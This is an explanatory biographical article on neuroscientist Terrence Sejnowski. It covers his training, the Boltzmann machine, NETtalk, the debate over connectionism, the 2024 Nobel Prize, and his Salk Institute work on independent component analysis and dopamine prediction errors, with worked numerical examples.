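# Terrence Sejnowski: building the field of neural computation, and his view of the dangers of AI

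## Who is Terrence Sejnowski, and how did he come to neural networks?

Terrence Joseph Sejnowski (born 13 August 1947 in Cleveland, Ohio) is an American neuroscientist who trained as a physicist. He is a professor at the Salk Institute for Biological Studies in San Diego, California, and one of the founders of computational neuroscience, which uses mathematical models, simulations and experiments to study how brains compute. In the early 1980s he and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton invented the Boltzmann machine, a learning method for neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units whose behaviour depends on learned numbers, and nearly all the well-known AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks. Sejnowski later founded the journal *Neural Computation* and became head of the foundation that runs NeurIPS, a yearly AI conference. Since 2022 he has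 written for the general public about large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and he takes a calmer view of their dangers than Hinton does.

### From physics to the brain

Sejnowski studied physics at the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland, now part of Case Western Reserve University, and graduated in 1968. He then went to Princeton University to work on black holes and gravitational waves under John Wheeler, a leading theorist of general relativity. Gravitational waves are ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts, and nobody had yet detected one. Sejnowski estimated the strength of waves from known sources and concluded that existing detectors needed to be about a thousand times more sensitive. According to *A Pioneering Mind*, a 2025 profile from Case Western Reserve University, he expected the necessary instruments to take 40 years. Physicists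 announced the first detection in 2016.

At Princeton he took classes in biology and psychology, where he learned about David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, and Mark Konishi's work on how barn owls locate sounds. He told the Salk Institute's podcast *Beyond Lab Walls* in 2025 that the brain seemed to him as mysterious as the cosmos. It was also easier to study. In an interview for Pacific Standard's *What Makes You So Smart, Computational Neuroscientist?* he recalled expecting a flood of data from biology, which a scientist could gather with his own hands and without a giant particle accelerator. Some of his friends in particle physics later had to look for other jobs.

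His new adviser at Princeton was John Hopfield, a physicist who had also turned to biology. Sejnowski finished his doctorate in 1978 with a thesis on a mathematical model of interacting neurons. That summer he took a ten-week laboratory course in neurobiology at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Forty years later, in *The Deep Learning Revolution*, Sejnowski (2018) described the course as his real passage from theoretical physics to neuroscience.

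After a year in Princeton's biology department he moved to Harvard Medical School, where he was a postdoctoral fellow with Stephen Kuffler from 1979 to 1981. Kuffler was an experimenter who specialised in synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. In 1953 he had shown that many cells in a cat's retina respond to a spot of light at the centre of their field of view and fall silent when the light covers the surrounding ring. His postdocs Hubel and Wiesel followed the same signals further into the brain. Sejnowski learned to record from living cells in one of the laboratories that had founded the modern study of vision. In 1982 he joined the biophysics department of Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore.

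He had met Hinton in 1979, when he applied to speak at a workshop on neural networks that Hinton was organising. In his application, Sejnowski said he had found the "machine code" of the brain. Hinton told Case Western Reserve University that he had been unable to decide whether the applicant was "crazy or brilliant". The two became friends. Both were convinced that a network with several layers of units could learn, an idea most of their colleagues thought hopeless.

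### Neural networks and the quarrel over symbols

A unit in a neural network is a very simplified model of a neuron. It receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the unit switches on. Suppose three inputs have the values 1, 0 and 1, the weights are 0.5, −0.8 and 0.7, and the threshold is 1. The total is 1.2, so the unit turns on. A positive weight acts like an excitatory synapse, and a negative weight like an inhibitory one. Learning means changing the weights, usually in small steps after each batch of examples, until the network produces the right outputs.

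In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, devised a learning procedure for the simplest such network, the perceptron, whose inputs connect directly to an output unit. Sejnowski's laboratory later trained a perceptron to tell men's faces from women's in photographs without hair or other obvious cues. It did about as well on new faces as the people in the laboratory.

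The perceptron has a limit, however, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed in a book at the end of the 1960s. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. For a single threshold unit to compute this, each weight must exceed the threshold, but their sum must not. The threshold also cannot be negative, because the unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so no pair of weights works. A network can compute "exclusive or" if it has a layer of units between input and output, called hidden units, but Rosenblatt's procedure could not train them. A training example shows what the output should have been, but not what any hidden unit should have done. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

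Sejnowski describes what followed as a lost generation. In his 2018 talk he said that the book stopped this line of research because nobody working on it could get money or a job. In a late 2024 UC San Diego interview, *The Brains Behind Today's AI Revolution*, he recalled that programs built on logic, rules and symbols were the "only game in town" when he began. This is the account of a participant whose side later prospered. Some work on networks did continue through the 1970s, including Hopfield's and Hinton's, but prevailing opinion was certainly against them.

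That opinion was about the mind as well as engineering. Stanford Report's *The cognitive research behind AI’s rise* (2024) explains that the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that using language means manipulating structured arrangements of symbols according to clear rules. On this view, the brain's wiring matters to psychology about as much as a computer's circuits matter to someone reading its program. The psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart disagreed. McClelland had studied recordings from single neurons and saw continuous, context-sensitive activity with no sign of discrete steps. Rumelhart argued that a reader uses letters, words and meaning all at once, each narrowing down the others. Their view that thinking arises from learning in networks of simple units became known as connectionism.

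Sejnowski and Hinton were connectionists, but they expected rules to keep a place in psychology. In 1985 they wrote with their student co-author David Ackley that a general learning rule would not make rule-based models unnecessary, because a large system needs description at several levels. They added that the hard questions about search and representation "do not magically disappear" in a network.

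### The Boltzmann machine

The Boltzmann machine starts from a network that Hopfield published in 1982. Each of its units is either on (1) or off (0), and each connection has the same weight in both directions. Any pattern of on and off units across the whole network has an energy, a single number that measures how badly the pattern fits the weights. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, defined it as

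E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ θᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the state of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, θᵢ is the threshold of unit i, and the first sum counts every pair once. For example, three units A, B and C could have thresholds of zero and weights of 3 between A and B, 2 between A and C, and −1 between B and C. With all three on, the energy is −(3 + 2 − 1) = −4. With C off, only the weight of 3 counts, and the energy is −3. Turning C on therefore improves the network's state by lowering its energy by 1.

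C can find this out without any view of the whole network. The energy gap between its off and on states equals its total input minus its threshold:

ΔEₖ = Σ wₖᵢ sᵢ − θₖ

For C this is 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. In Hopfield's network, a unit switches on when its gap is positive and off when the gap is negative, so the energy never rises and the network settles into a nearby minimum. Hopfield used the minima as memories. When the network starts from part of a stored pattern, it fills in the rest.

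Hinton and Sejnowski had a different use in mind, which Hinton (2024) illustrated in his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, with a line drawing of a solid object. A line on paper could depict many different three-dimensional edges, depending on how far away each end is. In his example, a network has a visible unit for every possible line and a hidden unit for every possible edge. Units for edges that would produce the same line inhibit each other, since only one of those edges can be there, and units for edges that meet at right angles support each other. With good weights, the lowest-energy patterns are then the sensible interpretations of the drawing. Hinton and Sejnowski still needed a way to find a low-energy pattern without getting stuck in a mediocre one, and a way to obtain good weights.

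For the search, they made the units noisy. A unit with energy gap ΔE switches on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ΔE/T))

where T acts like a temperature. At T = 1, unit C from the example turns on 73% of the time. At T = 4 the figure is 56%, close to a coin toss, and at T = 0.25 it is 98%. Because a unit sometimes makes the "wrong" choice, the network can climb out of a poor minimum. Ackley and colleagues started each run hot and lowered the temperature gradually, a technique that they borrowed from other researchers who had modelled it on the slow cooling of metals.

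If the temperature then stays fixed, the network reaches what physicists call thermal equilibrium. The units go on flickering, but the share of time that the network spends in each pattern stops changing. At that point the relative probability of two patterns depends only on the difference between their energies:

P(α) / P(β) = e^(−(E(α) − E(β))/T)

Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, and the machine is named after it. In the three-unit example at T = 1, the pattern with all units on occurs e (about 2.7) times as often as the pattern with only C off.

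This simple link between weights and probabilities made the learning problem tractable. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Fix ("clamp") the visible units to an example, let the hidden units settle to equilibrium, and measure how often each connected pair of units is on together. The average over all examples is pᵢⱼ.
2. Release the visible units, let the whole network run freely to equilibrium, and measure the same frequencies again. Call these p′ᵢⱼ.
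3. Change every weight by Δwᵢⱼ = ε(pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ), where ε is a small number that sets the size of the step.
4. Repeat until the two sets of frequencies match as closely as they can.

Hinton calls the clamped stage "wake" and the free-running stage "sleep". Learning strengthens the weights between units that are active together when data are present and weakens the weights between units that are active together during sleep. When the two stages match, the network running on its own produces patterns with the same frequencies as in the data it was shown.

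A case small enough to work by hand has two visible units and no hidden units, with T = 1 and the weight and thresholds starting at zero. In the examples, both units are on half the time and both are off half the time, so p = 0.5. With no weight between them, the units flip independently, so all four patterns are equally likely and both units are on together a quarter of the time, which gives p′ = 0.25. With ε = 1, the weight rises by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The pattern with both units on now has energy −0.25, which makes it e^0.25 = 1.28 times as likely as each of the others and raises p′ to 0.30. The next increase is therefore smaller, about 0.20. The thresholds learn by the same rule, as weights to an imaginary unit that is always on. They rise a little at this second step because each unit is now on slightly more often than in the examples.

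In the same example, the two units never disagree in the data, but the network would need an infinite weight to make disagreement impossible. Ackley and colleagues dealt with this by randomly flipping a few units in their training examples, so that every pattern had some chance of appearing.

Mathematically, the rule reduces a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the data's and the free-running network's. Each weight moves in the direction that shrinks the distance fastest, yet the change depends only on the behaviour of the two units it connects. That settled the credit-assignment problem in principle, because the rule can train hidden units without specifying what each should have done. It also impressed Sejnowski as a biologist, since synapses in the brain have access to local information too. He said in 2018 that this was the paper he was proudest of.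 He told Case Western Reserve University that at the time he and Hinton "were convinced that we had figured out how the brain works".

The three researchers tested the procedure on an encoding task. Two groups of four visible units were connected only through two hidden units, and each example turned on one unit in the first group and its partner in the second. The network had to learn a two-digit code for the four cases. It succeeded in all 250 trials, with a median of 110 learning cycles and a maximum of 1,810. With eight cases and three hidden units, it found all eight codes in 16 of 20 runs, and the median rose to 1,570 cycles. A larger network, with 40 cases and ten hidden units, reached 98.6% accuracy.

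Those cycles took so much computation that the method did not become dominant. In the smallest task, one cycle required 16 separate settlings, eight with examples clamped and eight without. Each settling lasted about 20 rounds, and each round was long enough to give every free unit one chance to change. A typical run took some 35,000 rounds to learn four codes in a network of ten units. Shorter measurements would make the learning steps unreliable, because the learning signal is a small difference between two noisy estimates. Ackley and colleagues called the algorithm "very slow" in their introduction, and Sejnowski later described the problems it solved in those years as toy problems.

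A practical version came 17 years later. Hinton removed the connections among the hidden units, so that they reach equilibrium in one step once an example is clamped, and replaced the long sleep stage with a brief reconstruction of the example. This shortcut, called contrastive divergence, is approximate but works well.

In announcing an award to Sejnowski, the Salk Institute (2026) called the original Boltzmann machine the first algorithm to solve learning in multilayer networks and still the most biologically plausible one. It was arguably not the first, since the Ukrainian mathematician Alexey Ivakhnenko had trained layered networks by another method in the 1960s. Its biological plausibility is a matter of degree. The learning rule is local, as a brain would need, but the theory assumes equal weights in both directions, while real synapses transmit signals one way.

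### NETtalk

In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, a faster method for training networks whose signals run in one direction, from input to output. Sejnowski used it for the program that made him known outside his field. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987), which he wrote with Charles Rosenberg, then at Princeton's Cognitive Science Laboratory, describes NETtalk, a network that learns to turn written English into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. English was a good test for the quarrel over symbols because its spelling is full of rules with exceptions. For example, "gave" and "brave" have a long vowel, but "have" does not. Commercial systems of the time used a large table of irregular words and hand-written rules for everything else.

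NETtalk reads text through a seven-letter window and predicts the sound of the middle letter, using the three letters on either side as context. The text moves through the window one letter at a time. Each position in the window has 29 input units, 26 for the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units represent features of articulation, such as whether the lips are involved or the vocal cords vibrate, and the other five mark stress and syllable boundaries. The program compares the output with the code for every phoneme and picks the closest. There are 16,240 connections between input and hidden units and 2,080 between hidden and output units. Each of the 309 units also has an adjustable threshold, which brings the total to 18,629 weights.

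Each unit in NETtalk gives an output between 0 and 1, following the same S-shaped curve as the probability in the Boltzmann machine. For each letter, the program computes the output and compares it with the right answer from a phonetic transcription. Each output unit gets an error signal, δ = (correct value − actual value) × slope of the curve at that point. The algorithm then assigns credit by passing these signals backward. Each hidden unit's error signal is the sum of the output units' signals, each multiplied by the weight leading to that output unit, times the hidden unit's own slope. Every weight changes in proportion to both the error signal at its receiving end and the activity at its sending end. Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged these changes over the letters of a word and adjusted the weights after each word. On their computer, a network of 10,000 weights processed about two letters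 a second.

They trained the network on a transcript of a first-grade child's informal talk and the 1,000 most common words from a pocket dictionary, then tested it on text that was not in the training material.

| Training material | Correct on trained text | Correct on new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 words of a child's speech | 95% | 78%, on the next 439 words from the same child |
| 1,000 common words, 120 hidden units | 98% | 77%, on a dictionary of 20,012 words |
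| 1,000 common words, two layers of 80 hidden units | 97% | 80%, on the same dictionary |

These are percentages of phonemes, and accuracy on whole words is lower. If errors fell at random, a network with 78% of phonemes right would pronounce a five-phoneme word perfectly less than a third of the time. The dictionary also contained the 1,000 training words, so the 77% and 80% slightly overstate accuracy on new words. Still, much of what the network learned from a very small sample of English carried over to words it had never seen. Five passes of training through the whole dictionary raised accuracy on it to 90%. According to notes that accompany the NETtalk data at ibiblio, an online archive, a network with an eleven-letter window was trained on 18,000 words in a later unpublished run and got 92% of the phonemes right in 2,000 unseen ones.

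Without hidden units, the network connected letters directly to sounds and could not get past 82% on the 1,000 common words. The network with hidden units could not have stored the dictionary word by word. Its weights held about 80,000 bits of information, by Sejnowski and Rosenberg's estimate, and the dictionary needed nearly two million.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg also grouped the hidden units' activity for 79 letter-to-sound pairings by similarity. Vowels separated completely from consonants, although nothing in the training procedure required that division. Three networks that started from different random weights ended with entirely different weights but nearly the same grouping. They suggested that neuroscientists may need to look for stable function in groups of cells, because single synapses could differ from one brain to the next.

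NETtalk's sound caught the public's attention. When its output was played through a commercial speech synthesiser, the untrained network babbled. It produced word-like strings once it had picked up word boundaries, and became understandable after about ten passes through the text. NETtalk got Sejnowski onto the *Today* show on American television. Its resemblance to a child learning to speak was partly an accident of the set-up, as the 1987 paper acknowledges. Children talk long before they read, and they know what words mean. NETtalk had no representation of whole words, meaning or grammar, so it had no principled way to choose between the two pronunciations of "read". The experimenters had also supplied the list of articulatory features.

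### What the critics replied

Defenders of symbols soon responded by criticizing connectionism as a theory of the mind. In 1988 Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which became the best-known statement of the case. They argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbol system explains this because both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. A connectionist network can learn to handle one without the other, so in their view connectionism doesn't explain why no human mind can think only one of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might be wired to behave like a symbol system, but said connectionism would then describe only the hardware that runs the real psychology.

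The same year, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince made a more detailed attack on a network by Rumelhart and McClelland that was closely related to NETtalk and learned the past tense of English verbs. They pointed out that its input was only sounds, so it could not tell "ring" from "wring", which have different past tenses. For some unfamiliar verbs it also produced forms that no child would say, such as "membled" for "mailed".

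NETtalk escapes some of this because Sejnowski and Rosenberg offered it as a small system for studying networks and said outright that it was too simple to model how children learn to read. But it could not rebut Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument either, since pronouncing letters requires very little structure. The decisive evidence about what networks can do came decades later, with language models that write grammatical sentences and handle who did what to whom without anyone having programmed in the rules. Sejnowski told UC San Diego in 2024 that the shift in AI had vindicated his and his colleagues' intuition. He is plainly right about the engineering. The psychological dispute is harder to settle, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's fallback position is that a network that does all this must have built something like a symbol system inside itself. Good performance alone cannot refute that claim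 about mechanism.

### The 2024 Nobel Prize

Sejnowski left Johns Hopkins for San Diego in 1988. In 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hopfield and Hinton, the two people who had done most to shape his early career, "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* page attributes the Boltzmann machine to Hinton and dates its creation to 1983–1985. In his Nobel lecture, however, Hinton said that he and Sejnowski had come upon a new use of Hopfield's networks together, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T’s Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate*, and his slides credit both men with the learning procedure.

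Some commentators thought the award odd. In *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…*, published in the philosophy magazine 3:16 AM, a critic objected that Boltzmann machines play no real role in language models or in today's AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, also voiced concerns about the physics prize in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, though he welcomed that week's chemistry prize for work on proteins. The objection about present-day systems is correct, and Hinton conceded it in his lecture. He said that stacks of simplified Boltzmann machines gave deep networks a good starting point for backpropagation between 2006 and 2011 and helped set off the deep learning boom, after which researchers found other ways to start. He compared them to an enzyme because they sped up the transition and then were no longer needed.

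In 1983 Hinton and Sejnowski had agreed that if only one of them won a Nobel for the Boltzmann machine, they would share the money. As soon as Hinton heard he had won the prize, he emailed Sejnowski to ask where to send his half. Sejnowski declined because Hinton had won for more than their joint work. On 13 October 2024, five days after the announcement, Sejnowski wrote about the awards in his online newsletter, *Brains and AI*, under the title "Nobel Prizes for AI" and the subtitle "Science Meets AI".

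Hinton eventually persuaded him to let $250,000 go towards a new annual award at NeurIPS, and Sejnowski insisted that it carry both their names. According to NeurIPS's *Announcing the 2025 Sejnowski-Hinton Prize* (2025), it honours recent papers that use insights from AI to advance theories of how the brain computes. The first prize went to Timothy Lillicrap and three colleagues for a 2016 paper on how a network could learn well from signals available at each synapse, the problem that had drawn Sejnowski to the Boltzmann machine. They found that backpropagation still works when the error signals travel back through fixed random weights, which a brain could supply more easily than an exact copy of the forward weights.

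## What has Sejnowski done at the Salk Institute?

Sejnowski arrived in San Diego in 1988 and set up the Computational Neurobiology Laboratory at the Salk Institute, a non-profit research centre founded in 1960 by Jonas Salk, who developed the first successful polio vaccine. He also became a professor at the neighbouring University of California, San Diego (UC San Diego). He still runs the laboratory. In the 1990s its members produced two pieces of theory that spread well beyond their own field: a method for separating mixed signals, which many researchers now use to clean up recordings of brain activity, and an explanation of what the brain chemical dopamine contributes to learning.

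### The laboratory and its funders

The group works back and forth between experiments and simulations. According to his Salk Institute profile, *Terrence Sejnowski, PhD*, he records the electrical activity of selected sets of cells, studies thin slices of brain tissue, and uses the results to build and correct computer models. One model simulates how sleep strengthens some memories and lets others fade. In mice, he blocked the function of astrocytes, star-shaped cells that sit among the neurons, and the animals stopped paying extra attention to new objects in their cages. In 2016 he and his collaborators reported that synapses in a reconstructed piece of rat brain came in about 26 distinguishable sizes. One synapse could then store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), and the Salk Institute announced that the brain's memory capacity was ten times higher than people had thought. The calculation assumes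 that the brain uses each size as a separate value.

From 1991 to 2018, much of the money for Sejnowski's work came from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, where he was an investigator. The institute is a private charity that employs selected scientists at their home institutions and supports them for years at a time, without requiring a separate application for each project. He also held government grants, including one from the National Institute of Mental Health that helped pay for the dopamine work. Since 2004 he has held the Francis Crick Chair, which the J.W. Kieckhefer Foundation funds. Crick, who discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson, spent his last decades at Salk studying consciousness and died in 2004.

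Sejnowski also directs Salk's Crick-Jacobs Center for Theoretical and Computational Biology, which dates from the same time. Joan Jacobs and her husband Irwin, a co-founder of the chip company Qualcomm, gave $7 million for it. The Salk Institute (2003) said when it announced the gift that the centre would help its scientists organise what they knew about the genes and proteins that regulate nerve cells and the networks those cells form. The centre brings physicists, mathematicians and engineers together with biologists. A later donation from the Jacobs family is paying for a new building at Salk that will house the expanded centre, according to the North Coast Current's *Donation will underwrite construction of the Joan and Irwin Jacobs*.

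At UC San Diego, Sejnowski co-directs the Institute for Neural Computation with the bioengineer Gert Cauwenberghs. The institute is a university research unit that has existed since 1990, according to its *From the Directors*. It has no single laboratory but connects 44 researchers from 14 disciplines, from neuroscience to economics. Its original aim was to use what they learned about brains to design new massively parallel computers. One part of the institute, the Swartz Center for Computational Neuroscience under Scott Makeig, studies brain rhythms and is named after a private foundation. In November 2025 the institute held a one-day meeting for its 35th anniversary.

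Several of the people who trained with Sejnowski later led their own research groups. Peter Dayan, a British theorist, and Read Montague, an American neuroscientist, were postdoctoral fellows in the early 1990s and developed the dopamine theory with him. Zachary Mainen, a doctoral student, studied the timing of nerve impulses. He and Sejnowski injected current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. They found that a steady current produced impulses at slightly different times on each repeat, while a fluctuating current, closer to what a neuron receives in a living brain, produced the same pattern each time to within a millisecond. Another postdoctoral fellow, Tony Bell, worked on separating mixed signals.

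### Separating mixed voices

Bell and Sejnowski worked on "blind separation", the task of recovering signals that have been mixed together. For example, when two people talk in a room with two microphones, each microphone picks up both voices in different proportions. Recovering the voices is called "blind" because nobody knows what the people said or how the room mixed the sounds. In the early 1990s the French researchers Christian Jutten and Jeanny Hérault had a neural network that could sometimes do it, but they had chosen parts of its learning rule by guesswork. Bell and Sejnowski derived a rule from a single principle in *A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation*. The fuller version, *An information-maximization approach to blind separation and blind deconvolution* (1995), appeared in Sejnowski's journal, *Neural Computation*.

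Their network has one output unit for each microphone. The unit's weighted total of the microphone signals, u, passes through the same S-shaped curve as in the Boltzmann machine and NETtalk:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Bell and Sejnowski's principle was that the outputs should carry as much information about the inputs as possible. Without noise, this amounts to maximising the entropy of the outputs, which measures how evenly they spread over the range from 0 to 1. An output that is always near 0.5 has low entropy, and so does one that is always close to 0 or 1.

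With a single input x and a single weight w, the rule that maximises entropy is

Δw ∝ 1/w + x(1 − 2y)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The term 1/w keeps the weight from shrinking to zero, where the output would never leave the middle of its range. The other term pulls the weight back when the output gets too close to 0 or 1. The two forces balance when the curve is steepest where the inputs are most common.

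Separation comes from applying the same principle to several outputs at once. For two outputs, the joint entropy is

H(y₁, y₂) = H(y₁) + H(y₂) − I(y₁, y₂)

Here I is the mutual information, the amount that one output reveals about the other. Maximising the left side tends to push I towards zero, and when I is zero the outputs are statistically independent. Two people's voices are independent sources, so the network can usually make its outputs independent only by giving each voice its own output. Researchers call this independent component analysis, or ICA. For two microphones the learning rule is

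Δw₁₁ ∝ w₂₂/D + x₁(1 − 2y₁)

Δw₁₂ ∝ −w₂₁/D + x₂(1 − 2y₁)

with D = w₁₁w₂₂ − w₁₂w₂₁, and the same again for output 2 with the indices swapped. The weight w₁₂ leads from microphone 2 to output 1. D falls to zero when the two outputs compute the same thing, and the first terms then become enormous and drive the outputs apart.

A small example shows the rule at work. Call the voices A and B, and let each microphone pick up the nearer voice at full strength and the other at half strength:

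x₁ = A + 0.5B

x₂ = 0.5A + B

The network starts with w₁₁ = w₂₂ = 1 and w₁₂ = w₂₁ = 0, so it just passes on the mixtures. The arithmetic is shorter if the speakers take turns. When A speaks and the sound has the value 2, the microphones register 2 and 1, and the outputs are 0.88 and 0.73. The rule gives Δw₁₂ = 1 × (1 − 1.76) = −0.76 and Δw₂₁ = 2 × (1 − 1.46) = −0.92. The changes are the same when the sound has the value −2, because both factors switch sign. When B speaks, the two changes are swapped. On average, both cross-weights change by −0.84, while w₁₁ and w₂₂ hardly change.

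Each output has therefore begun to subtract the other microphone. With a step size of 0.1, the cross-weights become −0.084, and B's strength in output 1 drops from 50% of A's to 43%. The changes shrink as the interference does. They stop when w₁₁ and w₂₂ are 1.6 and the cross-weights are −0.8, at which point output 1 receives

1.6(A + 0.5B) − 0.8(0.5A + B) = 1.2A

B has disappeared, so the network has found the right subtraction without any information about the room. The voice comes back 1.2 times as loud, because methods of this kind cannot distinguish between a loud speaker far from the microphone and a quiet one close by. They also cannot determine which voice should come out of which output.

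Bell and Sejnowski tested the rule on five speech recordings from three people. They mixed three-second segments on a computer with random weights, which turned all five signals into babble. After about 500,000 presentations of single time points, each output carried a different recording, which made up 95% of the output on average. They could not hear what remained of the others. The method also separated ten voices, while they could not get Jutten and Hérault's network to separate more than two on the same data.

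The test was easier than separating voices at a real party, where sound takes longer to reach a distant microphone and bounces off the walls. Bell and Sejnowski pointed out that their digital mixtures left out both effects. The basic method also needs at least as many microphones as sources. The signals must not follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, because mixtures of Gaussian signals look the same however they are rotated. Speech easily meets this condition because it consists of loud moments and many near-silences.

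ICA suits brain recordings better than sound recorded in a room, because voltages spread through the head almost instantly and so mix without delays or echoes. In electroencephalography, or EEG, electrodes on the scalp pick up tiny voltages from the brain. Each electrode records a mixture of activity from many places, along with much larger signals from blinks and muscles. In 1996 Makeig, Bell, Sejnowski and a colleague applied ICA to EEG. A blink typically ends up in its own component, which a researcher can delete before rebuilding the recording. Previously, researchers usually threw away every stretch of data that contained a blink. EEGLAB, free software that began in Sejnowski's laboratory, made removing blinks with ICA routine, and by 2012 it was the most widely used program for analysing EEG. Researchers still have to judge which components come from the brain, because ICA guarantees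 only that the components are as independent as it can make them.

Bell and Sejnowski later gave the algorithm small patches of photographs instead of sounds. The components it found were mostly edges at various angles, similar to the patterns that Hubel and Wiesel had found to activate cells in the visual cortex. The result supports the idea that the visual system has adapted to the statistics of natural scenes, although it doesn't show that the brain uses this algorithm.

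### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release over wide areas of the brain. By the early 1990s researchers had linked it to reward, movement and addiction, but some recordings did not fit the idea that it simply signalled pleasure. The physiologist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues had recorded from these neurons in monkeys. In one task a light came on, the monkey moved its hand to a lever, and half a second later it received a drop of juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkey had learned the task, they fired when the light came on and hardly reacted to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons almost stopped firing when the juice would have come.

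Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, explained all this by proposing that the neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. They took the mathematics from temporal difference learning, a method that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed in the 1980s for machines that learn from rewards. Its central formula is

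δ(t) = r(t) + V(t) − V(t − 1)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and V(t) is the animal's prediction at that time of all the reward still to come. A positive δ means that things have turned out better than expected, and a negative δ means worse. In the model, δ is how far the dopamine neurons fire above or below their resting rate. The prediction V comes from weights, one for each moment after the cue, and after each step the weight for the previous moment changes by

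Δw(t − 1) = η δ(t)

where η sets the speed of learning.

A short example shows how the burst moves. A light comes on at step 1 and juice worth 1 arrives at step 3, with η = 0.5 and all predictions starting at zero. On the first trial, δ is zero until the juice arrives at step 3, where δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The weight for step 2 rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5 at step 2, so δ = 0.5 there. The juice is now half predicted, so δ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at step 3. The error at step 2 also raises the weight for step 1.

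| Trial | δ at the light (step 1) | δ at step 2 | δ at the juice (step 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained animal, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The errors in each rewarded trial add up to 1, and learning moves them from the juice to the light, the earliest event that predicts it. They cannot move any earlier because nothing predicts the light. In the bottom row, the animal expects a reward of 1 and gets nothing, which produces the dip that Schultz's group had recorded. Montague and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation with the light at step 41 and the juice at step 54. The main burst shifted from the juice to the light over about 60 trials.

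They also predicted how people would play a card game with two decks, in which the pay-off from each deck depended on how often the player had chosen deck A in the last 40 draws. Other mixes of choices paid better in the long run, but a learner who follows immediate prediction errors should get stuck near the point where both decks pay the same. The model settled on deck A for 30% to 41% of its draws, and human players behaved similarly in preliminary experiments.

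A year later, *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the theory with Schultz's recordings and brought it to a much larger audience. Most accounts cite that article, which Sejnowski did not co-write. He shares credit for the theory, which he had worked out with his two former fellows, but the recordings were Schultz's and the learning method was Sutton and Barto's. The 1997 version of the theory also discounts later rewards by multiplying the next prediction by a factor between 0 and 1.

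Much of the theory has held up. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the similarity between dopamine signals and prediction errors probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Laboratories have found it in several species, using several ways of measuring dopamine. The most convincing test examined cause as well as correlation. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a sound then starts to accompany the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. According to the theory, this is because the rat already expects the food, so there is no error to learn from. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and her colleagues used light to switch on rats' dopamine neurons at the moment of the expected reward, and the rats did learn about the added cue, as they would if the artificial burst of dopamine acted as a prediction error.

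The claim that dopamine in general signals a reward prediction error has held up less well. Even in 1997, only 55% to 80% of the recorded neurons showed the pattern, and researchers have since found dopamine neurons that respond to movement or to features of a task. Dopamine in one region also climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects, though a small change in how the model calculates the value of being near the goal can explain this. It is harder to explain why dopamine neurons react when one reward replaces another of equal value, or why animals need dopamine to learn links between events that involve no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably about to revise the theory heavily or abandon it. Many of the alternatives keep the idea of a prediction error and extend it to information other than value.

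The model also doesn't predict how fast animals learn, because the learning rate η is a free parameter. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. Mice with one minute between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn, and mice with ten minutes between trials needed 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials in the ten-minute group. In the standard model, each pairing corrects a fixed fraction of the remaining error, so the model gives no reason to expect mice to learn as much in the same time from a tenth as many trials. Burke and colleagues explain the result with a theory in which a reward prompts the brain to look back for the cue that came before it.

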